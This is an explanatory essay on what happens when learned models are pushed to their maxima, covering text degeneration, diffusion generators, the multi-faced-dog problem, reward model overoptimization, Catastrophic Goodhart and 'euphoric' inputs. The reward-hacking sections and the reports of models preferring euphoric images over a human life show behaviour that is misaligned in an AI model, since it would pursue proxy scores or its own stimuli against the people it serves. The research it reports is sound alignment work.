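In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a language model that is small by current standards, write 5,000 continuations of web page openings, each up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They counted how many passages ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, and measured each passage's perplexity, which is how hard it was for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens.

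| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Most probable token at every step | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling from the likeliest 95% | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Beam search produced text that was much more predictable than human writing. With 64 or more candidates, it usually stopped immediately after the opening. The model also gave a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated, so a search that entered a loop tended to stay in it.

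Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human writing is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, training larger models the same way would not solve the problem. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes more of the problem to the data. Across five datasets, repetition in the training text correlated strongly with repetition in the output, and a change to the training procedure substantially reduced the repetition.

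Sampling from every token avoided loops but often produced nonsense. At any point in a text, tens of thousands of tokens are each unlikely, but together they come up too often. If each step had a 1 percent chance of producing a token that ruins the text, only about 13 percent of 200-token passages would avoid one. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, in which the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 percent.

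These results give some support to both sides of the 2022 dispute. Soares's defender predicted that the most probable essay would be a single word, perhaps repeated. This was close to correct for GPT-2, though translation did much better when the output was fixed at the right length. Grace's defenders were right that sampling from the same model produces ordinary writing, as long as the sampler excludes the least likely tokens.

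### The most probable picture

Image generators have a similar gap. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images that diffusion models make most probable. Ordinary sampling moves towards more probable images while adding random noise. Their method samples normally up to a chosen point and then stops adding noise, so the image continues towards a region of higher density.

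The result depended on when the switch happened. Switching early, while the image was still mostly noise, gave blank pictures. Switching midway gave cartoon drawings, and switching late gave blurry images. The models' training data consisted of photographs, including collections of faces and churches, and contained no cartoons. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the method's image had a higher probability density than any of 512 ordinary samples at every noise level tested.

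They also found that blurring real photographs of faces always raised the density, and that stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images with various amounts of blur, the density had a 97 percent correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size. An image with little detail gives the model less to predict, much as a short translation does.

Karczewski and colleagues' method finds the exact peak only when the data follow a Gaussian, so even more probable images may exist. Their results still refute the idea that a generator's probabilities are a safe measure of how good a face is, because an optimizer using them would rank a blurred face above a sharp one.

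Density measures how concentrated the model's outputs are around an image, not how face-like the image is, so this is not quite the test Soares asked for. The peak's location can even depend on the units. If the logarithm of a pixel's brightness follows a standard Gaussian, the most probable logarithm is 0, which corresponds to a brightness of 1, but the density of the brightness peaks at about 0.37. Using pixels as units can't fully explain the pattern, though, because Karczewski and colleagues found a similar one in diffusion models that work on compressed descriptions of images.

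### Turning up the guidance

Classifier guidance comes closer to the question, because it adds a score for the category people want. Soares's and Grace's defenders had argued about its simplest version, in which a second network steers a diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, showed how well it can work. At each step, a diffusion model predicts an average next image μ and an amount of random variation Σ around it. Guidance moves the average to

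μ + sΣ∇log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is a classifier's confidence that the partly formed image x belongs to category y. Guidance at strength s has the same effect as raising this confidence to the power s. The classifier was trained on noisy images, so it could judge images that were still forming.

With s = 1 and a generator that had not been trained on category labels, the classifier gave the images around 50 percent confidence, but they did not look like the intended category to people. Increasing s raised the confidence to nearly 100 percent and made the images look more like the intended category. At s = 10, a request for a Pembroke Welsh corgi produced images that mostly looked like corgis. Within this range, increasing the classifier's influence improved the match with human judgment, whereas in a search guided only by the classifier it makes the match worse.

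However, the images became less varied. Dhariwal and Nichol measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. For a generator that already used category labels, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.63 without guidance. At s = 1, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.52. At s = 10, they were 0.88 and 0.32. A combined measure of realism and variety was best at s = 1. If the same held for people, strong guidance would produce convincing people but fewer kinds of them.

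*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes a later method that needs no separate classifier. It compares the diffusion model's own predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference, which favours images that are much more common under the label than in general. Like classifier guidance, this method raises quality and reduces variety, so the improvement cannot come only from exploiting a separate classifier's mistakes.

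These results are the strongest evidence from generators in favor of Grace's defenders. They show that a learned score can guide a search without ruining the result, as long as the search stays close to typical images. But a tenfold increase in strength is a modest test, and at higher strengths the images may become less realistic, as happens with plans made by diffusion. Engineers also tune image generators directly on learned judgments of quality, which changes what they typically produce.

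### Dogs with several faces

Guidance still produces a sample, whereas score distillation uses the generator as an objective for an optimizer. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) used it in *DreamFusion* to create three-dimensional objects from captions without any three-dimensional training data. They call the procedure "DeepDream-like", but it adjusts an object rather than a picture.

The object begins as a random neural network that gives a colour and an opacity for every point in space. At each step, the program places a virtual camera somewhere around the object and produces the view x from there. It adds random noise ε to that view and asks an image model, which stays unchanged throughout, to predict the noise given the caption y. It then changes the numbers θ that define the object, using the gradient

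E[w(t)(ε̂ − ε) ∂x/∂θ]

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, w(t) is a weight that depends on the noise level t, ∂x/∂θ is how the view changes with each of the object's numbers, and E is the average over noise levels and random noise. The difference between predicted and actual noise shows how to change the view to make it more probable for that caption. After 15,000 steps from many camera positions, the object should look right from every side.

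Many objects looked good, but when given the caption "A bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat", the simplest version made a dog with several faces. Every side of it resembled a picture of a bulldog. Poole and colleagues also used CLIP models to check whether renderings matched their captions. On plain coloured views, the simplest version scored highest of all the versions they compared, even though its shapes were poor.

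The optimizer could also satisfy the image model by drawing a squirrel on a flat surface instead of building one. To discourage this, the team sometimes removed the colour, so that the shape alone had to resemble a squirrel. An earlier system, Dream Fields, built objects by maximizing a CLIP score directly. When the team reimplemented it, the version of CLIP used in the search matched 99.9 percent of the coloured objects to the right caption. Another version matched 78.6 percent of them, but only 1.3 percent of the shapes without colour, which is close to chance.

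Of these results, score distillation most clearly supports Soares's side. The image model could draw ordinary dogs, but an optimizer that used it as the standard to satisfy produced a monstrous one. The researchers wanted a normal dog and were not trying to fool the model. The failure also differs from the noise that classifiers produce, because the monster consists of good dog parts in the wrong number. Grace's point about noses still holds in a way, since the dog was not missing a face but had extra ones.

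### Why the faces multiply, and what helps

Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. *Dream-in-Style* (2024) attributes the problem to image models that learn from single views. Such a model can judge whether one picture shows a plausible dog without checking whether two pictures could show the same dog. Captions make this worse, as Poole and colleagues noted, because they usually describe an object from the angle people normally see, so they fit its back poorly.

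*Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) proposes a second cause, in the search itself. It shows that the usual forms of score distillation reduce to maximizing probability, so the views concentrate on whatever is most probable and lose variety. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of dog pictures show the face, 20 percent show a side and 10 percent show the back. An ordinary dog seen from four directions shows one face, two sides and one back, and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0028. A dog with four faces gets 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, about 86 times as much. Maximizing probability therefore favors the four-faced dog even if the image model has learned exactly how common each view is.

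Poole and colleagues had seen signs of this difficulty. They first tried to find highly probable images by minimizing the image model's training error directly, but the results were unrealistic even for 2D images. Score distillation worked better, but it needed a guidance strength of 100, much higher than in ordinary image generation, to avoid overly smooth objects. Even then, its results were often too smooth and too brightly coloured, and different random starts gave nearly the same object.

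The two explanations lead to different remedies. Poole and colleagues added "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the caption according to the camera's position, which improved the bulldog's shape. *Taming Mode Collapse* changes the objective so that it also rewards variety among the views, and reports that this reduces the extra faces. Other researchers improve the model that guides the optimizer. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) adds a second diffusion model that works on three-dimensional shape, and *Dream-in-Style* shows cases in which MVDream, an image model that handles several views together, reduced the problem. That is roughly the kind of improvement Shah expected from richer experience, since a model that has learned how views fit together can reject a dog with a face on every side.

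Hand counts are less encouraging than selected examples. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) ran each method on 100 captions and looked for extra faces. DreamFusion produced them in 69 percent of cases. Perp-Neg, which was designed to remove them, still produced them in 64 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2025, when *RecDreamer* compared a new one with three earlier ones, including Perp-Neg, on 22 captions. The new method works only if the image model gives side and back views some probability, so the researchers added descriptions of those views to every caption. A test on 22 captions can reveal a large improvement, but it is too small to show that the extra faces have become rare.

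## What happens when a model of human approval is maximized

Anyone can see that a bulldog with several faces is wrong, but people agree much less about what makes an answer helpful or a life good, or what counts as "human flourishing." The nearest counterpart to a concept of human flourishing in present AI systems is a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score how good an output is. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe reward models as the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI.

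To build one, developers show people a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. The network gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model is a better stand-in for a learned concept of flourishing than a cat detector is, because it has to rank good answers against better ones, while a classifier only has to put each picture in the right category. The training formula uses only the difference between two scores, so no score marks an answer as good enough. Developers also push outputs towards high scores, whereas people search for a classifier's maximum mostly out of curiosity. The analogy is still loose, because a reward model scores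 text rather than a world, and it learns what people approve of, which may not be good for them.

Pushing such a score too far might make answers gradually worse but still recognisable as answers, or it might make them collapse into degenerate outputs, such as gibberish that outscores every real answer. The five-step argument about an AI that cares slightly about people implies a collapse.

### Past the peak

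*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

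They optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the program gradually changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

To measure how far either method had moved the model from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

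KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the optimized model gives answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and his colleagues defined a distance d = √KL and set the original model's average gold score to 0. They found that the gold score R followed

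R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. In both laws the α term describes the early gain and the β term describes the later loss.

As an illustration with invented coefficients, let α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n law.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL in nats | Distance d | Gold score R |
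|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 12 quadrillion | 36 | 6 | 0 |

Sampling six answers per prompt gives more than half of the possible improvement. Quality peaks at about 22,000 answers, then falls, and beyond 12 quadrillion the optimized answers are worse than unoptimized ones. No laboratory could sample that many, so the last rows matter only for an optimizer far stronger than best-of-n sampling.

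Reinforcement learning can move a model much farther from its starting point because each step builds on the previous one. Its law implies a slower decline, with the gold score returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance under the best-of-n law. These ratios hold whatever the coefficients. Gao and his colleagues warn that the reinforcement-learning law probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

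The researchers proposed the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies did better. As the number of parameters grew, the coefficients changed smoothly and the decline became gentler. More data also helped once a proxy had learned from about 2,000 comparisons. Below that number, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. These trends resemble what Christiano expected of classifiers, that bigger networks and more data would make a learned judgment harder to exploit. However, the gold score still peaked and then fell for every proxy in the study.

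A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL.

Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true score plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among answers with a proxy score of u, the average true score is then

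u × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy in this model, but it never falls. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and his colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization carries the answers out of the range where the proxy learned its judgments. They give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

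Fresh judgments can delay the decline. If developers divide the optimization into k rounds and train a new proxy on new labels before each one, the reinforcement-learning law becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under this formula, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and his colleagues derived the formula by assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and they expect it to fail when k is large. Still, it somewhat supports Shah's insistence on continued learning.

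All of this is evidence of gradual loss. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers that the original model generates, so it would seldom have any gibberish to choose, even if the proxy scored gibberish highly. Taken literally, both laws imply that quality falls without limit as d grows, but that extrapolates far beyond the measurements.

Using a gold model also limits what the study can show. Gao and his colleagues point out that this setup misses any gap between the labels people give and what they want. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that human judges would notice.

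Later studies have found similar curves in other settings. Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too, and that the reinforcement-learning law fits them well when GPT-4 is the judge. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a new law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. These models are bigger and newer than Gao's, but the judge is still a network.

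### Rare answers with enormous scores

Developers usually try to keep a language model close to its original behaviour while they optimize it. They maximize

E[U] − λKL

where E[U] is the average reward-model score and λ is the weight on staying close. The KL term does roughly the job that an image prior does in feature visualization. In Gao's experiments it worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

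Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such a penalty can fail completely. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. What matters is how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In other words, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

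Some invented numbers show why this defeats the penalty. Suppose one in every x² of the original model's answers has an error above x, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A second model writes as the original does, except that 1 percent of its answers have an error above 1,000. This raises the average score by more than 10, while the penalty is only about 0.08 nats. A third model puts errors above a million into one answer in 100,000. Its average score also rises by more than 10, but its penalty is about 0.00015 nats. An optimizer can keep the whole gain and shrink the penalty towards zero by making the errors rarer and larger. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so their average true value hardly changes.

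This trick does not work when the error has a light tail. If only one answer in e^x has an error above x, each of the same two changes requires about 10 nats. Kwa and his colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and V has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably does not hold in practice.

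They also analysed an optimizer that picks at random from the answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the chosen answers back to that of unselected answers. So an AI that only wanted something to score high enough as "flourishing" could still have this problem, even though it stopped short of the maximum.

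The researchers examined two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail their scores have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked like bell curves, which have light tails, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts. If the chatbot produced this sequence 1 percent of the time, it would move more than 13 nats from its original behaviour and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

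The winning sequence was almost certainly gibberish, because the chatbot would write it with a probability of about e^−1340, roughly the same as picking 133 tokens at random. So an unconstrained search can find degenerate text that scores far higher than an average answer. But Kwa and his colleagues note that selecting high-scoring ordinary texts would raise the score far more for the same KL divergence, so this result does not show that gibberish beats the best real answers.

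Their theorem therefore describes a danger that these two reward models did not show. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the bad solutions, because many other solutions also score highly. Kwa and his colleagues suggest that capping the reward would prevent the failure. They still think heavy tails are common enough in the world that future sources of reward may have them. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

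In the failure they describe, nearly every answer stays the same, and a few bizarre ones account for the entire rise in the score.

### The best word and the worst

A search that stops early may miss the true maximum. Christian and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting replies to a single token, so they could check every one. They used ten open-source reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words and word fragments from many languages, emoji, bits of computer code and blank space.

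The smallest model scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity", several other spellings of "love", and words such as "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". A person might not choose "felicity", but these are sensible replies, and scraps of code or punctuation could easily have scored highest instead. Common words like "The" and "A" tended to dominate the most probable replies from language models already trained on human preferences. In this case, at least, the highest-scoring answer was much better than the most probable one.

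This result favours the optimists only slightly, because a quarter of a million options is a tiny space. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible replies of 20 tokens, which leaves far more room for strange maxima. Christian and colleagues report that the biases they found in single tokens also appear in longer sequences, which they found using a gradient-guided search.

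The bottom of the ranking was more troubling. The smallest model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and to words for murder, rape and massacre, as one would hope, but also to "blacks" and "pathologist". Across the models, Christian and colleagues found that references to some groups of people, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews", systematically received low scores. They suggest this may be an accident of training for harmlessness. Hateful text often mentions these groups, so a network that learns to give such text low scores could learn to do the same for any mention of the groups.

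An AI whose concept of a good world contained an error like this could do harm even without a degenerate maximum. It might produce recognisable, flourishing people, but fewer of the kinds of people whose names had lowered the score. This extrapolates a long way from one-word replies to an odd question. Still, the experiment shows that a learned standard can have a reasonable best answer and contain serious errors elsewhere, which anyone who looked only at the maximum would miss.

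The ten models also differed a lot from one another, even when they came from the same developer. They overvalued common tokens and distinguished more finely among good replies than among bad ones. They were more sensitive to positive words, but a prompt with a negative meaning reversed this, much as the wording of a question can sway people. If an AI learned a concept of human good in a similar way, the details might depend on its training run.

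### Pictures that people like less

Research on image generators includes human judgments, which Gao's study lacked. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces PAMELA, a model that predicts what a particular person will like. To test it, the researchers showed people an original image alongside versions optimized for PAMELA's predictions and versions optimized for two general-purpose scores, HPSv3 and Q-Align. HPSv3 is a learned score of human preference. The researchers used the viewers' choices to rate each type of image, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

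The original image received a rating of 1016, compared with 959 for the version optimized for HPSv3 and 922 for the one optimized for Q-Align. So optimizing a picture for a model of what people like made people like it less. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, viewers would prefer the HPSv3 version to the original about 42 percent of the time and the Q-Align version about 37 percent of the time, which is a clear but mild loss.

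Viewers generally preferred images optimized for PAMELA to the originals. PAMELA's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the result suggests that optimizing an image for a learned preference can improve it, at least in moderation.

Harder optimization can degrade the images or make them nearly identical. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators tuned on reward scores by earlier methods often drew over-detailed images full of fine noise. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of optimizing too far. In "semantic collapse" the content becomes unrecognisable, and in "diversity collapse" the generator keeps producing nearly the same picture.

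Reward-tuned image generators come closest to producing a degenerate object when they undergo semantic collapse. They start out drawing good pictures, but training them to maximize a learned score of human taste is enough to make their pictures unrecognisable to people. Engineers often avoid this by stopping the training early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping leaves the underlying cause in place.

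### What a model itself prefers

The debate about an AI that cares a little about people concerns the AI's own preferences, but a reward model represents someone else's. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched directly for what a language model likes best. They made inputs that maximize a model's expressed preferences and called these inputs "euphorics".

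Ren's team first had to measure the preferences. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical assessment of this and two similar studies, describes how they did it. They gave a model two transcripts, laid out as if they were its own past conversations, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices they gave each experience an average utility and a spread, which represents how much the model's valuation of it varies. They did this for 56 models and found that larger models chose more consistently.

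For text, the search then used reinforcement learning to write descriptions that a model would prefer to others in these comparisons. The best one for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, good friends and a loved one's hand, then ends with a string of words such as "safe, loved, happy, content". It resembles an overdone greeting card, but it is a scene of people enjoying life, and a person can see its appeal.

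In contrived tests, though, models chose such a text over saving a human life. The description is pleasant, but hardly anyone would value it that highly. The problem was more how much the models valued the text than what it described.

The image search turned out very differently. The researchers adjusted the pixels of small images by gradient descent, and the results look like static to people. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, gives figures for one vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The model's utility for the image started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after around 75 of 500 steps, and levelled off near +4.5. When ranked with 644 written descriptions, euphoric images came above 97 to 100 percent of them, including ones in which someone cures cancer or ends world hunger.

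This is the clearest case so far of a degenerate object ranking highest in a model's own preferences. As in the cat test, the search optimized only for a high score, with nothing to favour natural-looking images. This search could set every pixel freely, while the text search had to work through language, and their results differ much as they did in feature visualization.

But the models described the images as kittens, baby pandas, hearts and smiley faces, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, rather than as noise. These are ordinary things to like, which suggests that much of the error was in what the models perceived and less of it in what they preferred. If so, an AI that wanted real babies to laugh would have a reason to reject the picture if it could find out that it contained none, while an AI that wanted only the experience of seeing such a picture would not. The experiment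 cannot distinguish these cases because the models had no way to check what they were looking at.

The preference affected behaviour. In one test, a model repeatedly chose among four unlabelled options and saw an image after each choice. One option led to euphoric images, which look like static, two led to natural images that the model liked to varying degrees, and one led to images designed to be as unpleasant as possible. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that three vision-language models learned through trial and error to favour the euphoric option, choosing it 61, 78 and 82 percent of the time over 100 rounds. Random choice would select it 25 percent of the time.

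The search had used only the comparisons, but the models also rated their own happiness higher, at 6.5 out of 7 on average, up from 5.3, and wrote more cheerful text. Their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not noticeably drop, so the images had not simply impaired the models generally. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another, which suggests that each model has its own strange maximum.

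These may not be preferences in the full sense. Williams argues that the evidence fits several other readings. A model might be judging which experience is more valuable, or playing the role of an assistant who would enjoy it. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised the same doubt about role-play in comments to *Fortune* about the study (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*).

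How much the model's answers tell us about what an AI would build depends largely on whether they come from something that would guide the system when it acts on its own. Whether the model feels anything matters little here. If a model is only predicting what a cheerful assistant would say, the static maximizes a prediction about a character, and a more capable system pursuing other aims might not produce it.

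## What robust training changes

Most of the classifiers used to make the fooling images and noisy maxima were trained on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training instead trains a network on photographs altered to mislead it. Engineers developed it to protect classifiers from attackers, but it also changes what a plain search for a high score finds. The images found by searching these more robust networks are the best evidence so far that a learned concept could pass the cat test.

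### Practising on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its average loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, aimed to lower the worst loss near each photograph instead:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

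Here x is a photograph, y is its label, δ is an alteration and ε is the largest size of alteration allowed. The inner part finds the alteration that misleads the network most, and the outer part adjusts the network to do well despite it. E is the average over the training data. If this average is close to zero, hardly any permitted alteration of a training photograph can fool the network.

Most of the experiments below measure the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each value by less than 1 percent of its range.

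In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier with ε = 3. One training step went as follows.

1. The program took a batch of 256 labelled photographs and gave each one a random alteration within the limit.
2. It moved each photograph a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raised the loss fastest. If the total alteration was now larger than 3, the program shrank it back to 3.
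3. It repeated this move until it had made seven in all.
4. It then adjusted the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, keeping the original labels.

The network had changed, so the next batch needed new alterations. Because of the seven moves, each training step took about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

This training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns. Suppose, for example, that typical pictures of cats and dogs are 20 units apart in outline and 2 units apart in fine texture. An alteration of size 3 can turn a cat's texture into a dog's, but it can move the outline only 15 percent of the way. A network that relied on texture would mislabel the altered cats, so the training would reduce the weight the network gave to texture.

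The program is not guaranteed to find the worst alteration. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, every run ended at a similar loss. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best recogniser of handwritten digits still labelled more than 89 percent of images correctly, but their best network for CIFAR-10 labelled only 46 percent correctly. They also found that robust networks must be considerably larger than ordinary ones, as Christiano guessed a year later.

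### What a search finds in a robust network

Soon afterwards, researchers tried making pictures by searching for images that a robust classifier scored highly. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximized the scores for whole categories. Engstrom and colleagues maximized single units in the layer just before the network's decision. Both groups searched over pixels directly, without an image prior.

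| Search | Starting image | Distance allowed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues, new pictures of a category | Random blur based on the category's training photographs | 40 | 60 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, turning a photograph into another category | Photographs | 300 | 500 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, single units | Photographs, noise or plain grey | 1,000 | 200 |

Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and no two images of this size can be more than 388 apart. The limit of 1,000 therefore could not constrain the search, but the search took 200 steps of size 1 and may have stopped well short of the maximum.

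The new pictures came from a classifier trained with ε = 3 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Santurkar and colleagues published random samples, which they describe as diverse and realistic. The results still resembled the target category when the search could move up to a distance of 300 from a photograph. The classifier had learned a good deal about how objects look, even though it identified only 45 percent of photographs correctly.

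The new pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one automatic measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier confidently recognises a varied set of images. The new pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. The new pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures did well on the Inception Score because they are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to make other classifiers confident too. Even a search on a robust classifier may therefore have been exploiting errors that many networks share.

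The starting images also helped. The blur used to start a cat already had the colours and rough layout of a typical cat photograph, and a limit of 40 kept the search fairly close to that blur.

The experiment on single units avoids that problem, because some of its searches began from noise or plain grey. In a robust network, searches on a given unit produced the same recognisable feature, such as stripes or red limbs, from every starting image. That feature also appeared in the photographs that activated the unit most. The same search on an ordinary network gave meaningless patterns, or images that still looked much like the starting point. However, recognisable units do not guarantee a recognisable animal, because an image can be full of stripes without showing a zebra.

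Engstrom and colleagues found that training on tiny alterations to photographs changed the networks' behaviour far beyond the trained range. This weakens one argument for pessimism, that such training can't affect a network's scores far from any photograph because volume grows so fast with distance in the space of possible images that training covers almost none of what these searches crossed. No theorem guarantees the wider effect, and a stronger search might still find something strange.

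Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.1 percent for an ordinary network to 57.9 percent for a robust one of the same design. When an attacker could make alterations of size 3, the ordinary network got 0.1 percent right and the robust one 35.2 percent. With only nine broad animal categories, the robust network got 92.4 percent right on ordinary photographs and 81.9 percent under attack.

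Robust training also doesn't correct a mistaken association with a large, visible feature, like the arm that a classifier had learned to count as part of a dumbbell. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras and to withstand limited changes to each pixel. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and altering pictures of zebras to raise its "horse" score did not turn the zebras into horses. Small changes can't remove a sky, so the training would not have discouraged the network from using it.

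Robust classifiers can also guide image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaces the ordinary classifier in classifier guidance with an adversarially trained one and reports better pictures. This suggests that a better detector helps even when a generator already keeps the search close to typical images.

### Changing what people see

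Many of these judgments about what looked recognisable came from the researchers themselves, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested 119 people recruited online. Their experiment, which encouraged Davis, used one ordinary classifier and three robust ones, trained with ε = 1, 3 and 10. They altered pictures to change how each classifier labelled them, then checked whether people's judgments changed too.

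Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The main comparisons used alterations of size 30 or less, because random alterations of that size do not affect what people see. An alteration of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes each number by about 8 percent of its range.

Alterations designed with the ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. At size 30, alterations designed with the classifier trained at ε = 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, versus 11 percent by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the new category, within the same size limit, had no effect. Follow-up tests with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave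 similar results.

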